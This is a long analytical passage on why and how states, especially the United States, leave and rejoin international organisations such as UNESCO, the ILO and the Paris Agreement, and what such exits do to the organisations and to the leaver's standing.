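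Most Americans preferred to stay, but not strongly, and the preference was weaker among a Republican president's own voters. Opinion may also shift in response to the decision. Researchers writing for Good Authority found that signals of withdrawal reduced public support for the Paris Agreement in the United States and Argentina, especially among the leader's supporters. A poll taken before an exit is therefore a poor guide to how much the exit will hurt a president politically.

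### Threats, notices and the postal union

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, states carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to withdraw. The two researchers see threats mainly as a way to bargain. In 2018, for example, Trump threatened to leave NATO. The allies sped up their plans to spend 2 per cent of national income on defence, and the United States stayed.

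The 90 per cent of threats that were not carried out include threats that the government never meant, threats that worked, and threats that a later government dropped, so the figure does not measure bluffing alone. Members who ignore a threat because nine in ten are not carried out may be ignoring one that the government would drop only if they gave way.

A formal notice of withdrawal is a much stronger sign that a country will leave than a president's statement that it might. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas list 14 completed American withdrawals since 1919. They also mention two notices that the United States retracted, one sent to the Universal Postal Union in 2018 and the other to WHO in 2020. There may have been other retractions, so the United States has gone through with at most about seven in eight of its notices.

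Even formal notice of withdrawal does not make an exit certain, as the US dispute with the Universal Postal Union shows. The union is a UN agency that sets the rules for international mail, including what one country's postal service pays another to deliver its letters and small parcels. Under the old rates, China paid so little that sending a small parcel from there to an American address could cost less than posting it within the United States. The Trump administration gave a year's notice in October 2018 and said it would stay if the union let it set its own rates. At a special congress in September 2019, members agreed that countries receiving large amounts of mail could start setting their own rates in July 2020, with a slower change for others. The United States retracted its notice in October 2019, just before it would have taken effect.

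Several things made this bargain possible. The United States objected to one set of charges, and everyone could see whether the union had met its demand. Some other countries that import many parcels had the same complaint. The notice period also gave members a fixed date by which to settle. These conditions did not guarantee a deal, but an observer in late 2018 could have known all of them. They would have been a better guide than either general rate, whether the 90 per cent of threats to leave that are not carried out or the seven in eight American notices that end in withdrawal.

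The other retraction, of the notice to WHO, happened because Trump lost an election during the notice period, not because of bargaining. Predicting the outcome of a notice therefore requires asking both whether the organisation can give the government what it wants and who will be in office when the period ends.

### Why the average misleads for one powerful state

The United States made 13 withdrawals in the 78 years from 1945 to 2022, which gives a rough base rate of one every six years. It belongs to about 90 formal organisations, so its chance of leaving any particular one was about 0.19 per cent a year, or 0.7 per cent over a four-year presidential term. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the country belonged to fewer organisations in the early decades. This rate is higher than the worldwide one but still tiny. A forecaster who relied on it in January 2025 would have expected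 less than one exit during Trump's second term.

Within twelve months the administration had given notice to WHO and UNESCO and announced that it would leave six more formal organisations. Eight out of 90 is 9 per cent in one year, nearly fifty times the base rate. Eight is also more than twice the usual annual total for all countries combined.

The calculation went wrong because it treats each membership in each year as independent, when one government's attitude affects all of its memberships at once. Suppose, for illustration, that one government in ten leaves eight organisations in its first year and the other nine follow the historical rate of 0.17 a year. The average is then 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.17, or about 0.95 exits, which is far too high for nine of the governments and far too low for the other. A useful prediction depends on knowing which kind of government has taken office, and a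 long-run average does not show that.

A simple variable for a change of government does not solve this. In the regression, a move between left, centre and right had no clear effect on withdrawals, presumably because most new governments, whatever their politics, have no interest in withdrawing.

### The list of January 2026

In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation to which the United States belonged, with recommendations on which to leave due within 180 days. The order was better evidence than the base rate. In a July post on their book, *Exit from International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) asked whether the country would now leave organisations "en masse". They replied that nobody could predict this. They wrote that a sharp rise would break with the past pattern but would also fit earlier spikes around wars and upheavals. This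 honest answer, from the two people who knew the data best, was compatible with almost any outcome.

The deadline passed in August, but the list of 66 did not appear until the following January. It named 31 UN entities and 35 others (Sobhan, 2026, *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations*). Only six of the 66 were formal organisations, so the number exaggerates the change in formal membership. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas name four of them: the International Tropical Timber Organization, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, a centre for restoring cultural property, and the Colombo Plan Council, which promotes development in Asia. Many of the rest were forums, funds, coalitions or parts of the UN. Four were regional commissions of the same UN council. The United States had no membership to give up in the UN University or the board on which the heads of UN agencies meet,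 because neither has states as members.

A forecaster could have guessed fairly well which subjects the abandoned bodies would cover. Most dealt with climate, labour, migration and similar issues on which the administration disagreed with most other governments, and such disagreement has been the best predictor of exits so far. The types of formal organisation it left were also familiar, since the bodies for timber, lead and zinc resembled those for tin, coffee and rubber that earlier presidents had left.

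The bodies the United States did not leave are at least as informative as the ones it left. It stayed in the UN itself, where it has a veto, and the World Bank, where it has the most votes. It also stayed in several standard-setting bodies. According to Michigan Public's *U.S. to exit 66 international organizations in further retreat from global cooperation* (2026), American officials said they wanted to spend money on gaining influence in standard-setting UN bodies where the country competes with China. The examples were the ITU, the International Maritime Organization (which makes rules for shipping), and the ILO. The administration paid the ITU during 2025, when it was paying very few UN bodies, which supports the claim.

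Rivalry with China has been a reason for the United States to stay in some international bodies and to leave, or threaten to leave, others. Trump cited China's influence when he announced the first exit from WHO, and he gave notice to the postal union because of China's low postal rates. Rivalry seems to favour staying where the government thinks it can still win, as at the American-led ITU. The administration makes that judgment internally, and outsiders can usually see it only afterwards.

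The list also fits badly with the idea that exit is a form of bargaining. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the organisations redundant, wasteful, badly run or a threat to American sovereignty, but he did not set terms on which the United States would stay. The other members of the postal union knew what to offer, whereas the lead and zinc group had no demand to respond to. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think some of the announced exits may not happen, because many of the bodies have waiting periods during which the government could change its mind. That is possible, but without a demand, a reversal would depend on a change in Washington rather than a concession from the members.

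### The exit from the anti-corruption group

According to ASIL, the American Society of International Law, the administration was still reviewing other bodies when the State Department published its list of 66. The administration later gave notice of withdrawal to GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, on 28 September 2026.

There had been only two earlier departures from GRECO, so its own history would have given no warning, but there were signs elsewhere. In January the United States had left another Council of Europe body, the Venice Commission, which advises on constitutional law. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026) reports that a week before the GRECO announcement, the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe said the United States had declined to invite its members to observe the November elections. Someone watching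 how the administration treated European bodies that examine US domestic affairs might have put GRECO near the top of a list of likely exits, but probably could not have named the month.

GRECO does monitoring, so it is closer to a verification body than most of those on the January list. The count of withdrawals would probably not include it, because the Council of Europe created it and the researchers leave out offshoots of other organisations. ABC News also reports that the administration is considering further exits.

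## How states return, and on what terms

About half of the states that withdraw from a formal international organisation later rejoin it, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. At that rate, the United States would eventually return to about three of the six formal organisations on its January 2026 list. The average doesn't show which ones, how long it would stay away, or what it would have lost by the time it returned.

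### How many states return

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have given different figures for how often states return after withdrawing from international organizations. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an early draft of their work, put the share at 40 per cent. In 2026 they wrote "half" in one place and "over half" in another. Their most exact count, in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), covers only economically powerful states, which returned after 53 of 108 withdrawals, or 49 per cent. A range of 40 to 50 per cent fits these figures better than their statement that "most" withdrawals are temporary.

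The share of states that return also depends on when the data end. The data on exits run to 2022, so a state that left in 2019 had three years to return, while one that left in 1950 had 72. If neither had returned by 2022, a simple share counts both as having stayed away, so it understates the eventual rate of return.

The American record shows how much one late return can change the share of withdrawals that a state reverses. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas list 12 American withdrawals between 1919 and 2011, six of which were later reversed. The United States then left UNESCO and the International Coffee Organization in 2018, so by the end of 2022 it had reversed six of 14, or 43 per cent. When it rejoined UNESCO in July 2023, the share rose to half.

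Some states cannot rejoin because the organisation they left no longer exists. The United States left the International Tin Council in 1982, and the council closed in 1990.

Suspended states come back much more often than states that withdraw. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* puts the return rate for suspended states at almost 80 per cent. Organisations usually tell a suspended member what conditions it must meet to be readmitted, and they sometimes readmit it before it has met them all. A state that leaves by choice gets no such conditions, and it may not want to return.

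### How long they stay away

A withdrawal and return involve four dates: the notice of withdrawal, the day the withdrawal takes effect, the announcement of the return, and the day the return takes effect. Authors often mix them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that the United States left UNESCO in 1983 and again in 2018, but 1983 is the year of the notice, while 2018 is the year the exit took effect.

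| Exit | Notice | Exit took effect | Return took effect | Time outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, ILO | November 1975 | November 1977 | February 1980 | 2 years 3 months |
| US, UNESCO | December 1983 | 31 December 1984 | 1 October 2003 | 18 years 9 months |
| US, UNESCO | October 2017 | 31 December 2018 | 10 July 2023 | 4 years 6 months |
| US, UNESCO | July 2025 | Due 31 December 2026 | | |
| US, Paris Agreement | November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | 19 February 2021 | 107 days |
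| Iceland, whaling commission | December 1991 | 30 June 1992 | October 2002 | 10 years 3 months |

In their research on whether organisations survive exits, the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas date each exit by the year it was announced. They explain that the other members start to react then, often a year or two before the state leaves. This suits their purpose but overstates how long a state was absent. Counted from the announcement, the United States was away from the ILO for five years, but it was outside the organisation for less than half of that time.

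Their publications don't give an average time away, but they do give years for 14 completed returns. The median absence is 11 years, counting most absences from the announcement of withdrawal. Indonesia had the shortest, two years from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the United States had the longest, 52 years from a council for marine science. Only two of the 14 returns came within four years. The researchers chose these cases as examples, so the median is only a rough guide. Still, an absence as short as a single presidential term would be unusual.

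### Returning on the old terms

Some states rejoin a body under much the same rules as when they left. Others return after the body has made reforms they wanted. In a few cases, the returning state imposes new terms on the members or has to accept new terms from them.

Returns on the old terms usually follow a change at home. South Africa left the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in the 1960s and the International Organization for Migration around 1980, after other members had moved to exclude it over apartheid. It rejoined them in 1993 and 1997. Indonesia left the IMF in 1965 under President Sukarno and returned in 1967, after General Suharto had taken power. The change can also be financial. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003 because it could not justify contributing $550,000 a year while short of foreign currency,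 and it decided to rejoin when its finances had improved.

The United States also rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021, when only its own government had changed. President Biden sent the papers on his first day in office, and the other parties had no vote on the return. They had postponed their 2020 conference because of the pandemic, so the United States missed no annual conference while it was outside. It still had to produce a new emissions target. President Obama had pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, but the United States had paid only $1 billion of it, and Biden's government paid only half of the remaining $2 billion.

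The current US absence from the Paris Agreement will leave the United States at a greater disadvantage than the earlier one, even if the next president wants to end it immediately. By January 2029 the parties will have held three annual conferences without the United States as a member and finished their second five-yearly review of collective progress, due in 2028. A returning government can accept the results of that review but can't change them.

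The American break with the IAEA in 1982 was much milder. The political scientist Mark Imber examined it in a 1989 book, along with the American exits from the ILO and UNESCO. American officials defended all three by complaining of "politicization", meaning that technical agencies were spending time on political disputes, often about Israel.

In September 1982 the IAEA's General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials by 41 votes to 39. Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq the year before. The American delegates walked out, and the United States suspended its participation while it reconsidered its membership. Because it never gave notice of withdrawal, it remained a member and could return simply by attending again. It did so about five months later, after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a member with full rights.

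The US government wanted an assurance on one point, which the agency could give in writing. The agency did not change its rules, and the same president was in office throughout. The United States missed some months of meetings but kept its place on the Board of Governors. A state loses the least by returning this way, but it was possible only because the United States had not actually left.

### Returning after reform

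The clearest example of a state returning after reform is the United States' return to the ILO. The ILO is unusual because each country sends delegates for workers and employers as well as for the government. In the withdrawal notice of November 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger complained that communist governments controlled the delegates who were supposed to speak for workers and employers, and that the ILO condemned abuses in some countries but ignored them in others. He also complained that it passed judgment on governments without a fair hearing and spent too much time on politics unrelated to labour.

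The two-year notice period ended without a settlement, and President Carter let the United States' withdrawal from the International Labour Organization take effect in November 1977. The United States rejoined in February 1980. Carter said the members had strengthened the independence of worker and employer delegates, investigated violations in several countries, including the Soviet Union, and reinforced the right to a fair hearing.

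The United States left and rejoined the ILO under the same president, Carter, so a change of government cannot explain its return. The ILO's behaviour had changed on the points the United States had complained about, but the reform was limited. It consisted mostly of votes and investigations, and the Soviet bloc kept its seats, including those for workers and employers who were not independent of the state. Carter accepted a visible improvement, much as Congress later accepted less than it had demanded from the UN in their dispute over money.

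Returning was simple, because any UN member can join the ILO by formally accepting its constitution. The United States had missed two annual conferences while it was out, and the other members adopted four labour conventions at them. This was a small loss, because the United States ratifies very few ILO conventions. It did ratify one of the four in 1995, on how governments should organise their labour ministries.

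### The United States and UNESCO

The two American returns to UNESCO had quite different causes.

The United States first left UNESCO at the end of 1984, and Britain left a year later. UNESCO got a new director-general in 1987, and its members soon abandoned the plan for a "new world information and communication order", which Western governments feared would give states more control over the press. Another director-general, appointed in 1999, cut senior posts and changed how the organisation hired staff. President George W. Bush announced in September 2002 that the United States would return, saying that UNESCO had "been reformed".

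Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas classify the US return to UNESCO in 2003 as one that followed reform. The timing suggests that reform was not enough. Britain rejoined in 1997, within months of electing a Labour government. The Clinton administration agreed in the 1990s that UNESCO had improved but said it could not afford the contribution. Bush announced the US return in the same speech in which he asked the UN General Assembly to act against Iraq, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see the return partly as an attempt to win support for that war. The reforms made rejoining easy to justify, and the United States rejoined when it needed goodwill.

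The United States quickly regained some of what it had lost. The other members elected it to the Executive Board in the same month, and in 2005 an American became head of UNESCO's education work. But for almost nineteen years the members had adopted declarations and treaties without an American vote, including a 2001 convention on shipwrecks and other underwater heritage, which the United States has never joined. Membership did not guarantee influence. In 2005 UNESCO adopted a convention on cultural diversity by 148 votes to 2, with only the United States and Israel voting against it.

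The United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011, after the agency admitted Palestine, and its second exit took effect at the end of 2018. This absence was much shorter than the first, but in November 2021, while the United States was out, UNESCO's 193 members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, the first global standard on the subject. A Chinese diplomat, Qu Xing, had become deputy director-general in 2018, and with American contributions gone, China was the largest contributor.

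Congress had refused to let Obama waive the laws on Palestine for UNESCO. In December 2022, persuaded by rivalry with China, it allowed the president to waive them if this would help the United States counter Chinese influence or serve other national interests. Officials argued that the country could not compete with China over technology while it was absent from a body that sets standards for science and education. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add that the government recognised improvements in UNESCO's management and finances. The original cause of the dispute, Palestine's membership, remained.

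In June 2023 the State Department proposed to rejoin UNESCO and to ask Congress for $150 million for the following year and similar amounts after that, until the United States had paid off the $619 million it owed. As a UN member the United States had a right to join, but it wanted the members to accept this plan and restore its full rights while it still owed the money. They agreed by 132 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. The membership took effect on 10 July, and by November the United States was back on the Executive Board.

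The United States returned to UNESCO mostly on the old terms. UNESCO asked for no new commitment and let it repay its $619 million debt in instalments. At $150 million a year, repayment would have taken a little over four years, running into the US government's 2028 fiscal year. The United States is due to leave again at the end of 2026, before the last instalments.

Concern about China's influence did not keep the United States in UNESCO for long. According to press reports, White House officials even cited pro-Chinese bias as one of their reasons for leaving in 2025.

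A president who took office in January 2029 could send UNESCO another letter seeking to rejoin, but paying would be harder. Congress made its waiver temporary, so the government would probably need a new one before it could send any money. Without a waiver, the United States would build up arrears from its first day as a member and lose its vote two years later.

### Returning on new terms

Iceland used its return to escape a rule that had bound it before it left. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to stop all commercial whaling. A member could avoid being bound by objecting within a fixed period, as Norway did, but Iceland's parliament narrowly decided not to object. After that period, Iceland could no longer object while it remained a member, and it left in 1992.

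In 2001 Iceland tried to rejoin with a reservation, a statement that it accepted the convention except for the ban. The commission voted against accepting the reservation and treated Iceland as an observer. In October 2002 Iceland tried again and promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006. The commission admitted it by 19 votes to 18. Several governments objected, and a few, including Mexico and New Zealand, refused to treat the convention as in force between them and Iceland. Icelandic whalers resumed commercial hunting in October 2006.

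Iceland's policy and the whaling ban were both unchanged, but by leaving and rejoining, Iceland had replaced an unconditional promise with a conditional one. It spent ten years outside the commission, and so had no vote when the members made the Southern Ocean a whale sanctuary. Nineteen governments accepted Iceland's terms, presumably because the commission would gain a member that would at least report its catches and attend the debates.

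Bolivia did the same much faster with the UN's 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, which forbids chewing coca leaf, a traditional practice in the Andes. It left at the start of 2012 and rejoined about a year later with a reservation for coca. The convention allows such a reservation unless a third of the parties object, and only 15 of more than 180 did. A state can therefore change its own duties by leaving a treaty briefly and rejoining, if the treaty has no rule on reservations or has a rule that is easy to satisfy. Drafters can prevent this by forbidding reservations, as the Paris Agreement does.

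When China sought to return to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), by contrast, the members imposed the terms. China was a founding party in 1948, but the Nationalist government withdrew two years later, after losing the mainland and fleeing to Taiwan. The communist government in Beijing never accepted the withdrawal as valid, and in July 1986 it asked to "resume" China's place.

A government resuming its place in the GATT could claim that it was already a party, whereas a new applicant had to negotiate terms of entry, including tariff cuts, with the existing members. The Soviet Union had been able to resume its seat at WHO because WHO maintained that it had never left. The main GATT members rejected the equivalent claim from China and negotiated with it in substance as a newcomer. The talks stalled after the Chinese government crushed the protests of 1989 and were still unfinished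 when the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the GATT in 1995, which left China with no old seat to resume.

China joined the WTO in December 2001, 15 years after its request. For 12 years, other members could restrict surges in imports from China more easily than surges in imports from one another. For 15 years, they could use special methods to calculate whether Chinese goods were being sold too cheaply. They also reviewed China's compliance every year for eight years. The rules had also expanded since the Nationalists left the GATT, which was mainly about tariffs on goods. The WTO also covered services and intellectual property, and had a court-like system for disputes.

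Most of these terms had little to do with the 1950 exit. Members worried about the size of the Chinese economy and the state's control over it, and they would have demanded safeguards from any such applicant. But the exit gave them the opportunity, because if China had kept its seat, it could have refused terms that no existing member had to accept.

The entry rules explain much of the difference between these cases. Any UN member can join the ILO or UNESCO without the consent of the other members, so those organisations could not demand concessions from the United States when it returned. Joining the GATT required an agreement with the existing members, and they demanded heavy concessions from China. An organisation's founders therefore mostly settle the terms of return when they write the rules for new members.

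### A stable pattern or a discount on the state's word

The American record up to 2017 looks fairly stable, and exits and returns did not follow party lines. A Republican administration gave notice that it would leave the ILO, and a Democratic president carried out the exit and later reversed it. Republican presidents took the country out of UNESCO for the first time and first brought it back. Even Trump's first administration rejoined the International Exhibitions Bureau in 2017, when Minnesota wanted to host a world's fair. In those years, the United States usually returned when a dispute had faded or the government had found a new use for its membership.

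Since then, American withdrawals and returns at UNESCO, the Paris Agreement and WHO have all followed changes of party in the White House. Trump gave notice, Biden reversed it, and Trump gave notice again. Successive periods of American membership in UNESCO have lasted 38 years, 15 years and, if the coming exit takes effect, three and a half years. A return now mainly reflects who won the last election, so the other members can no longer take it as a sign that the United States has resolved its dispute with them.

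A return is worth less if the country may leave again. Suppose there is an even chance at each presidential election that the winner will take the country out. The chance that it stays in through three elections is then one in eight. A body could still accept the returning member's money and hold meetings with it, but it would be unwise to rely on that member for half the cost of a twelve-year programme.

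States that leave repeatedly can still become lasting members. The Netherlands left the whaling commission in 1959, returned in 1962, left again in 1970, and has stayed since returning in 1977. Britain is also among the states that leave international organisations most often, as Vabulas says in Khan's *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book "Exit from International Organizations"*, but it has remained in UNESCO since 1997 under governments of both main parties. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), she and von Borzyskowski expect most states that leave to return if the past pattern holds, but allow that future exits may differ. Their data end in 2022, before the latest reversals, so they can't show whether the pattern will hold.

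If other states now trust American commitments less, they have not shown it when readmitting the United States. UNESCO's members took it back by a large majority in 2023 and gave it a board seat within months. The United States had promised them $619 million, so they had good reason to welcome it whether or not they expected it to stay. A mild reaction to the next exit would not prove that trust is intact either. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that the damage to a state's reputation depends on the reputation it already had. A government that everyone expects to leave may lose little by leaving, because other states have already lowered their trust in it.

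An organisation's planning is better evidence of whether it expects a returning state to stay. When the United States gave notice of withdrawal in July 2025, UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, said the organisation had expected it and prepared. UNESCO had found other donors, and the American contribution was by then about 8 per cent of its total resources. It had welcomed the United States back two years earlier without making its finances depend on the country staying.

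## What a departure does to the remaining members and to the leaver's reputation

The United States has left UNESCO twice and is due to leave again in December, but UNESCO still operates. Most organisations survive a member's departure, though some do less afterwards. Former partners tend to be slightly less willing to join treaties with a state that has left.

### Whether organisations survive

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied how organisations end by following 532 formal organisations from 1909 to 2014, then checked the results with data up to 2020. They count an organisation as dead when it has fewer than three members, goes ten years without a full meeting, or closes its secretariat. They don't count mergers or handovers to a successor, such as the GATT's to the WTO, as deaths. By this definition, 136 of the 532 died, but the risk in any single year was only 0.7 per cent.

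They used a Cox model, which compares organisations of the same age, to estimate how much a member's announcement that it will leave multiplies an organisation's risk of death. The main model estimates this risk in the following year and adjusts for each organisation's region, subject, size and membership rules, and for the two world wars. The table converts the published coefficients into multipliers.

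| Event or feature | Risk of death multiplied by | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Any member announces its exit | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Each additional member leaving in the same year | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| A founding member announces its exit | 5.3 | 1.4 to 20 |
| An economically powerful member announces its exit | Almost 0 | Not meaningful |
| The body is technical or scientific, not economic | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.9 |

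The exit of an average member has no statistically significant effect on the risk that the organisation will cease to exist. The researchers had predicted this, because a state that leaves has usually disagreed with the other members, who still want the organisation. But organisations so rarely cease to exist that the model could easily miss a real effect. The data are consistent with anything from a sixfold increase in the risk to a fall of more than half.

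The published model also shows no clear effect when several members leave together. In an earlier draft, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the risk rose with the share of members leaving, so the evidence on group exits is unsettled. The published version omits the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance that collapsed in 1979 when Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left and only Britain remained. The researchers excluded it because the exits and the collapse were the same event. That is reasonable in a test of cause and effect, but it leaves out a case in which a group exit was plainly fatal. Other bodies have replaced the members they lost. The Central European Free Trade Agreement lost well over half of its members to the EU in 2004, but new states joined and it continues.

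A founder's exit raises the estimated risk that an organisation will die in the following year to about 3.7 per cent. The data contain only 74 such exits, so the result probably rests on two or three deaths. Some founders were also leaving a body that was already failing. The International Tin Council, for example, existed to support the price of tin, but demand fell sharply in the early 1980s. The United States and Brazil, which the study classes as founders, declined to sign the council's new agreement in 1982. By 1985 the council could no longer hold up the price, and it closed in 1990. New technology and tin from non-members had made its task nearly impossible, regardless of who its members were.

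Surprisingly, the researchers conclude that the exit of an economically powerful member is associated with a better chance of the organisation's survival. They count a member as powerful if it is in the top fifth by national income or among the organisation's three largest economies. The published coefficient is −37, which would mean that the exit removes practically all risk of death. A model produces a number like that when no organisation in the group died in the year it covers. There were about 100 exits by powerful members, so at the ordinary death rate of 0.7 per cent, one would expect 0.7 deaths in the year after. Even if these exits had no effect, the chance of no deaths would be about one half. The result shows that such exits are seldom fatal within a year, but it is hardly evidence that they help.

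Over a longer period, five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member died, compared with a quarter of all organisations. But organisations that last longer have more years in which to lose a powerful member, so this comparison is biased towards survivors. The results for founders and powerful members also stop being statistically significant when the researchers date exits by the year they took effect. The researchers suggest that the remaining members may have adapted by then.

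An organisation can sometimes gain from a powerful member's exit. When the United States left UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, in 1996, the agency lost a quarter of its budget, cut its staff and reorganised. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of these reforms, although Britain left fifteen years later. Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money. The remaining members may also find it easier to agree. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 after failing to end the commission's ban on commercial whaling, and the governments that opposed whaling became a more united majority.

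The researchers also suggest that organisations survive because powerful members come back. Organisations were less likely to die after exits that were followed by a return, and somewhat more likely to die after exits that weren't. This correlation can't show that returns keep organisations alive, because a state can only rejoin an organisation that still exists.

The researchers also acknowledge a selection problem. A powerful state can leave a robust organisation without losing much, since the other members will keep it running and the leaver may still benefit from its work. It has more reason to stay in a fragile one that it needs. If powerful states mostly leave bodies that would have survived anyway, those exits are weak evidence of what happens when a state leaves a body that depends on it. The International Bauxite Association depended on Australia, which produced 30 per cent of the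 world's bauxite. Australia announced its exit in 1991, and the association dissolved within a few years.

Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *After Exit*, examined 115 occasions between 1945 and 2020 on which the United States stopped supporting a treaty or organisation, including by cutting off funding. He argues that co-operation is more likely to last if other powerful states remain and are willing to lead, or if the institution has capacities and legitimacy of its own. It is less likely to last if the United States controls something essential to the task, such as nuclear weapons or a large share of carbon emissions. His statistical results support these expectations. The Iran nuclear deal is an example of failure. The United States left and put pressure on the remaining parties, and Iran then stopped complying. The Paris Agreement was better placed to last, and its members strengthened its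 rules after the first American exit.

Public opinion also makes it somewhat easier for other governments to continue with an agreement after a member leaves. The political scientist Sabrina Arias reports in Good Authority that support for global agreements largely holds up around the world when the United States leaves them.

### How partners treat a state that has left

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) tests two views of what happens when a state leaves a treaty. One is that leaving damages the state's reputation, so every other government should trust it less, because withdrawals are public. The other is that an exit only reveals that interests have changed and has no effect of its own. The study covers 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, which states left on 572 occasions while other parties stayed. Schmidt used only the 222 initial exits, because one departure can prompt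 others.

For every pair of states, he counted how many treaties one of them ratified each year that the leaver already belonged to. Canada, for instance, ratified four treaties in 1975 that the United States had already ratified, so its count towards the United States for that year is four. He then compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar states outside it, which he matched on trade, power, form of government and earlier treaty-making with the leaver. This is a difference-in-differences design:

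effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

In Schmidt's illustration, the average count falls from 1.5 to 0.5 among members and from 1 to 0.5 among non-members, who did not experience the exit. The members' average fell by 0.5 more than the non-members' average, so the estimated effect of the exit is −0.5.

Schmidt found that after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with it over seven years, relative to non-members. The gap was 5.3 per cent one year after the exit and 9.8 per cent after four. Non-members did not significantly change their behaviour, which is hard to explain if leaving damages a state's reputation everywhere. Schmidt concludes that an exit mainly damages relations with the remaining members. He also found no consistent decline before states announced their exit, so already deteriorating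 relations don't easily explain the result.

The effect is modest. An average treaty in the data has about 25 members, and on earlier trends they would together have made 368 ratifications of treaties with the leaver over seven years. Schmidt's estimate implies 339, a little over one fewer per member. Ratifications are also an indirect measure of co-operation with one state, since a government seldom joins a treaty with 150 parties because of one of them.

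Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced ratifications on other subjects, while exits from environmental and human rights treaties mostly affected their own fields. Schmidt argues that this is because partners feel the loss more directly when an economic or military arrangement breaks down. Because only nine of the 222 exits were from security agreements, he studied one of them in detail.

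In March 1966 President de Gaulle announced that France would leave NATO's integrated military command, though not the alliance itself. Schmidt classes this as an exit from the agreement on the status of allied forces in one another's countries. American troops had to leave France, and NATO moved its headquarters from Paris to Brussels. The US defence secretary estimated the American cost at $175 million to $275 million. President Johnson told his officials to avoid recriminations and reprisals, but they were angry. American and West German officials sought hard terms for letting French troops stay in Germany. Britain and the United States also used France's isolation to advance their own plans, including a round of tariff cuts.

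NATO members ratified fewer treaties with France from 1966, relative to other countries, but were back at the earlier level by 1972. De Gaulle had resigned in 1969 and died the following year. Many allies had expected to outlast him, so they may have blamed him more than France. Across all the exits, though, the effect of leaving was about as large whether or not the leader changed afterwards.

An exit can also change how quickly the remaining members reform their rules. In separate research on treaty development, Schmidt finds that withdrawal speeds up reform of the abandoned treaty, because the remaining members have to repair it, but slows reform of other treaties by damaging relations in those negotiations. A technical body might therefore improve after a departure while related talks slow.

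### Trade agreements, ratings and council seats

Bakaki and Bohmelt (2023) found in *New Deals “The Second After Leaving?”* that leaving an economic organisation lowered a state's chance of making a bilateral trade agreement in the following year. Supporters of Brexit, by contrast, had argued that Britain would quickly conclude its own trade agreements once it was free of the EU. A year is short for trade talks, so the finding may partly reflect how long negotiations take to start.

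Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report two other consequences of exit. Firms that assess political risk for investors are more likely to downgrade a country after it exits, and the country is less likely to win a non-permanent seat on the UN Security Council. In their book, "exit" covers suspensions as well as withdrawals. The total of 488 exits since 1914 in their policy brief (2026) presumably includes both too. Organisations often suspend a state after a coup or violence against its own people, which would alarm investors and lose the state votes even without a suspension. The penalty for a peaceful, voluntary withdrawal could therefore be smaller than the one they report for all exits.

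Leaving sometimes changes very little. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite a 2016 article by Clint Peinhardt and Rachel Wellhausen on states that withdrew from investment treaties. These states kept most or all of the international legal protections for foreign investors, because investment law has thousands of overlapping treaties and others still applied. Partners may still resent such an exit, so this does not contradict Schmidt, but it suggests that the practical effect of leaving depends on whether a substitute exists. The IAEA has no equivalent that a departing state could rely on instead.

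### Whether the averages apply to a superpower

Most of the states behind these averages need their partners more than their partners need them. The United States, by contrast, has the world's largest economy and a wide network of alliances. It also holds a permanent seat on the Security Council, so it doesn't have to win election to one, and its membership of UNESCO has little to do with why investors buy its debt.

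Schmidt's results nevertheless suggest that power does not protect a state that leaves. Partners' ratifications fell more when a major power left than when another state did. He attributes this to publicity, since a major power's exit is hard to ignore. Removing any single country from the data, including the United States, did not change the overall result.

His figure is hard to apply directly to recent American exits. His data end in 2010, and he estimated the effect of one exit at a time, so multiplying 7.9 per cent by the 66 departures announced in January 2026 would not give their combined effect. He also counts only treaties that the leaver has already joined. The United States has stayed out of many widely ratified treaties, including the UN convention on the law of the sea, so its partners have fewer chances to show their displeasure in this way. They could instead make agreements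 without it, or ask for more in return when it wants something, but a count of ratifications would miss both.

Most plausibly, a superpower's partners keep the co-operation they cannot do without and become more reluctant about the rest. Under an AI agreement, other states might therefore readily take back a country with leading AI companies but refuse to accept burdensome limits on themselves in exchange for its promise to stay.

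### Who takes the empty places

Critics of the American exits often warn that China will take over the bodies the United States leaves. The Nation (2026), for example, argued that leaving an Asian agreement on sharing information about piracy "risks ceding leadership space to strategic competitors". So far there is only limited evidence of such a takeover.

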